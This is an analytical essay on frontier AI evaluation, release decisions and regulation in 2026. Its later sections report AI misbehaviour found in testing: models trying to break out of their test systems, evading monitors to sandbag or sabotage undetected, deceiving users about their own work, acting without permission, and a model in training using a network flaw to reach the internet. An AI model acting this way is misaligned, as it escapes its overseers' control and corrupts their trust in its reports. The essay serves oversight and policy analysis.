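METR's assessment is unusual because most outside testers start with a model that customers can already use, and by then the developer may have a better one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Internal models aren't necessarily far ahead of public ones. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 index points. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Model 4 scored much higher. A public model might therefore be a good substitute for the best internal one in some months and a poor one in others, and outsiders won't know which is true at any given time.

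Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies can run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computation than the public can. That number is very rough, but large amounts of computation clearly matter on some tasks. OpenAI's system for the Navier–Stokes problem used both an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents working at once.

If the best internal model is L months ahead of the tested one, evaluators should add that lead to the time the test takes:

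2^((T + L)/d)

If a public model is one month behind and testing it takes three months, the 3.6-month doubling time gives a factor of about 2.2 instead of 1.8.

Open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones. METR's mid-2025 tests of DeepSeek's models implied a gap of roughly half a year, but that comparison covers one developer and is well over a year old, so it is only a rough guide to the current gap.

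Because open models lag behind closed ones, tests of closed models are useful as an early warning. If a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January and open models follow in July, defenders have six months before people can use that ability without the developer's filters. A trial that starts in January and takes eight months would finish in September, after the open models had caught up.

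### Whether checkable tasks overstate the pace

These estimates come mainly from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to improve with reinforcement learning. Understanding AI argues that this could create a growing gap between the abilities people measure and the ones they care about. Work that takes weeks or months often depends on other people, its goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Researchers struggle to measure human performance on such work, let alone a model's.

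Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks. Its summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recent pace look fast. METR also says the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

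Records from real work suggest any overstatement could be large. Naam's rule of thumb was that five points on the Epoch index doubled a model's 80% time horizon. If the rule held for Anthropic's index, 29 points a year would mean a doubling about every two months. Yet in OpenAI's records of its own research, the implied 80% horizon barely changed between March and October. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, and the rule may not hold for Anthropic's index, but the difference is a good reason not to treat index points as a measure of dependable work.

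Test results probably go out of date at different speeds for different kinds of work. A failure on a programming task may be a poor guide to what models can do a few months later. The finding that agents gave up on good research directions too early could last longer, because training has improved that kind of judgement less. Only repeating the experiment would show whether the finding still holds.

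### How evaluators can keep up

Evaluators need to prepare tasks that today's models can't do so that they can test next year's models. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours in a year, or ten working weeks. At the slower rate it would reach about 130 hours, just over three weeks. Paying people to spend ten weeks on each task would be very expensive, so some of these tasks will need a different measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps completed in a long simulated attack.

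If every model fails a task, nobody can tell from the scores whether it is hard or broken. To find out, someone has to solve it, or at least check that a correct solution would pass. Expert vetting alone did not catch FrontierMath's many errors.

The index gives a rough idea of how long a new benchmark will last. If the benchmark's steepness is 0.2, the best score goes from 12% to 88% as the leading models gain 20 points on the index. That would take about eight months at 29 points a year, compared with 16 months at the earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

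Repeating a small test on each major release is often more useful than running a large test once. Testers can reuse the tasks, human baselines and marking rules, so each new result takes less work than the first and is easy to compare with the last. But reuse also raises the risk of contamination, so testers should keep some tasks private and add new ones each time.

Evaluators can also publish a forecast for the next model before testing it. If the current best score on the same benchmark is 12%, the index would give a forecast of about 38% in six months at the earlier rate and about 71% at the recent one. The actual score would show which trend predicted better. Such forecasts have often been too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even Anthropic's published estimate had risen from at least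 1.5 times to 1.7 times in the weeks before METR's report.

Because forecasts can be wrong, evaluators should warn of a danger before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose they consider a 160-hour time horizon dangerous, testing takes three months, and the best internal model is one month ahead of the tested one. They should then warn when the tested model reaches about 74 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, 108 hours if they double every seven months, or 40 hours if they double every two. The right margin for a specific danger, such as hacking, depends on how quickly models are improving at that task, which may differ from their rate of improvement on software tasks in general.

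## What fast progress means for decisions to release

A developer deciding whether to release a model has the same problem as evaluators who try to keep up. Its test results show what testers got out of the model by a certain date, but the harm depends on what other people get out of it later. The usual argument for caution goes like this:

1. A test shows the least a model can do, not the most.
2. After release, people find ways to get more out of a model than its testers did.
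3. Nobody can undo some releases, or some of the damage they cause.
4. A developer should therefore stop well short of the level it considers dangerous, or add safeguards that would still work if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests showed.

### How well the premises hold up

Tests generally give only a lower limit on what a model can do. The exceptions are scores inflated by cheating or contamination, which would make a developer too cautious.

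A released model may stay the same while the tools around it improve and token budgets grow. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, a larger token budget raised the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If a developer considered 10 hours dangerous but tested at the smaller budget, it would clear the model, and users could then exceed the limit for about $10 an attempt.

If users can multiply a model's measured horizon by a factor g, the developer should release it only if:

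measured horizon × g < dangerous horizon

With g equal to 7, the developer in this example would have to stop at about 1.4 hours. But nobody knows g in advance, and it varies by task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can draw as much capability out of a model as the whole internet will, so companies have to allow for this when they set their thresholds.

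Whether a release is reversible depends mainly on who holds the weights. Once a company publishes them, it can't get them back, so it has to allow for every improvement in tools for as long as people use the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, so it has to allow only for improvements made in the time it takes to notice a problem and respond. It still can't recover data that an attacker has already stolen.

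### Harm, adoption and the cost of waiting

Critics of this argument point out that a more capable model does not necessarily cause more harm. The best evidence is the biology trial, in which models that did well on written tests did not clearly help novices complete the laboratory work. The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out an attack itself by running commands.

Adoption is also slow because most organisations take years to change how they work. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic upheaval. It is less reassuring about misuse, since a few skilled attackers can do serious damage long before the average company has learned to use the model.

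Delaying a release also has drawbacks. If a model can find security flaws, software companies could use it to fix them before attackers have a similar tool. While the developer holds the model back, those flaws stay open. And if a rival is about to release a model with the same abilities, waiting may achieve very little.

A simple rule puts these objections together. If a delay costs C and lowers the probability of a harm H by Δp, it is worthwhile when:

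Δp × H > C

A delay that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. A delay reduces that chance less when a rival is about to release its own model, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. The rival's release matters less if the danger is that the developer's own model will act without permission, since safeguards on that model work whatever other companies do.

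### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

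Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions, which don't require any outsider's agreement.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

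| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level; paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
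| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

The decision of 7 August comes closest to the margin argument. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. The company then tightened controls 25 days before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. If it had waited for proof, staff would have kept using the model under weaker security.

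OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later evidence. With experts directing the assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI seems to have extrapolated somewhat from these cases, erring on the side of caution.

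OpenAI released the model in stages. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, and more defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses requests for such work. This gives defenders a head start over attackers, provided OpenAI can tell the two apart.

Outside testers had little time to influence the release decision. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra before release but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

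### When a developer can't say "it isn't able to"

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do anything dangerous. If that is true, the developer doesn't have to show that its filters work or that its customers are honest. OpenAI gave up this argument for Astra's cyber abilities on 1 September. It then had to show that criminals couldn't get dangerous help from the model and that the model wouldn't attack anything on its own.

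OpenAI's evidence on misuse comes from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 83% of the time. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

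To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests. If Astra made no attempts in 300 tests, for example, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

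Tests of safeguards can overestimate what they measure, which is the opposite of the problem with tests of ability. A tester who breaks a filter proves that it has a flaw, but if the tester fails, someone more skilled may still succeed. Developers therefore need a safety margin here as well, which is one reason to use several layers of protection.

One of those layers got weaker with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It probably did behave better, but some of the drop could be because its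 misbehaviour was harder to detect.

These safeguards have drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the public version may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to loosen such controls, so outsiders need to know if it does.

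### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

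OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold, then held back the next one because of these two faults in its behaviour. A release policy based only on capability thresholds would have missed them. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

On 28 September, the day news of the cancellation broke, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical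 industries already use safety cases.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a test finds no problem, the developer still has to explain why the test would have found one if it existed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this idea to both development and deployment, so a company would need a convincing argument for each.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review a training run. The team running the training writes the case for it, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another staff member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run stops automatically.

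The dissent report is a good idea because people are bad at finding flaws in their own arguments. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be far better than current practice.

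By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. Readers will be able to judge them better if it publishes one.

### Models go to work before their release

Developers use new models themselves before customers can, so a check just before release may come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that some staff began using. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring it.

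The attack on Hugging Face in July also came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, its public products had better safeguards than the models it was testing.

Tighter containment didn't completely solve the problem. On 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

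METR thinks capability testing before deployment is not enough by itself to manage these risks. Developers partly accept this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically schedule tests during training and after deployment as well. But Charnock and colleagues point out that, until embedded evaluators arrived, outsiders had mostly tested models through an external interface just before release.

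OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it gets wider access, so its own behaviour matters more.

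This rightly puts the first big decision before internal use, but outsiders still have little say at that point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models but covers internal models only in some cases.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Few of the current rules require outside testing, and only the European Union's give a regulator clear power over a model's release.

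| Rule | Does it require outside testing? | Timing | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign the voluntary Code | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit of large developers | From 2028 | None listed |
| California SB 813 | No; the state approves qualified evaluators | Approvals by 2028 | None |
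| California AB 1405 | No; AI auditors must register | By 2029 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No; large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | From January 2027 | None; the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Promised by the companies, but not legally binding | Signed September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, by licensed evaluators | Every six months, if Congress passes it | None listed |

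The entries marked "none listed" are based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills, which mentions no power to block a release under either measure.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that ignores its demands. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would usually be reacting to one already on the market, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

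NPR reported in the autumn that no law yet mandated outside evaluations. Illinois will come closest when its audits begin, but auditors there will check whether a company complies with the state's law, which includes having a published safety framework. A company could pass by following its own framework, even if the framework set the danger level too high. The audits are also infrequent. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between yearly audits and about threefold between the six-monthly assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act.

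Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the version and setting examined, so a new version would need another review. This is sound in principle, since GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace, but reviewing every new version would take many more evaluators than now exist. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers to consider harms short of catastrophe, such as the real harm an employer could do by screening job applicants with a model.

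Other proposals vary in how much they would let governments do. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would introduce audits twice a year but override some state laws. Anthropic has suggested its own bill, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have to show that the danger was imminent, so "cannot rule out", the standard OpenAI used for Astra in August, would probably not be enough.

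Courts can also act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The claim is untested, but a large penalty could make developers more careful even without a licensing system.

### The dispute over pace

Some of the strongest calls to slow frontier AI development now come from the companies doing it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that around the start of December, Dario Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to safety incidents.

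Hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand.

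They also say that OpenAI's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Common rules would reduce that problem. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested a more informal approach, in which Anthropic would hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development.

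Opponents worry about who would benefit. Business Today, which covered OpenAI's position in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, has also carried accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are slowing AI progress, and asked whether their real aim is to control the market. The suspicion is reasonable because rules that leading companies help write can suit them better than smaller competitors, but a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first.

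OpenAI makes part of the case for speed. It says commercial competition gives users more choice and keeps power from becoming too concentrated, and that governments increasingly see the strongest systems as a matter of national security. A government that thinks this way may be reluctant to slow its own companies while foreign ones continue. To address this, OpenAI proposes an international standard, but the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

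The two sides disagree partly about how close the danger is. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes early rules look more urgent, but the weak results from real work suggest there may be more time. Someone who expects slow adoption and easily corrected mistakes will see a pause as mostly wasted money. A person who worries about a sudden, irreversible loss of control will accept a long delay even if they think that outcome is unlikely.

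Any agreed limit also needs a measure that companies can't easily dispute. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't saturate as quickly as exam scores.

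But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra did far better with maximum reasoning effort than with none, yet its perplexity on a fixed text would be the same at both settings. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss abilities that appear only when someone pays for more computation. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code.
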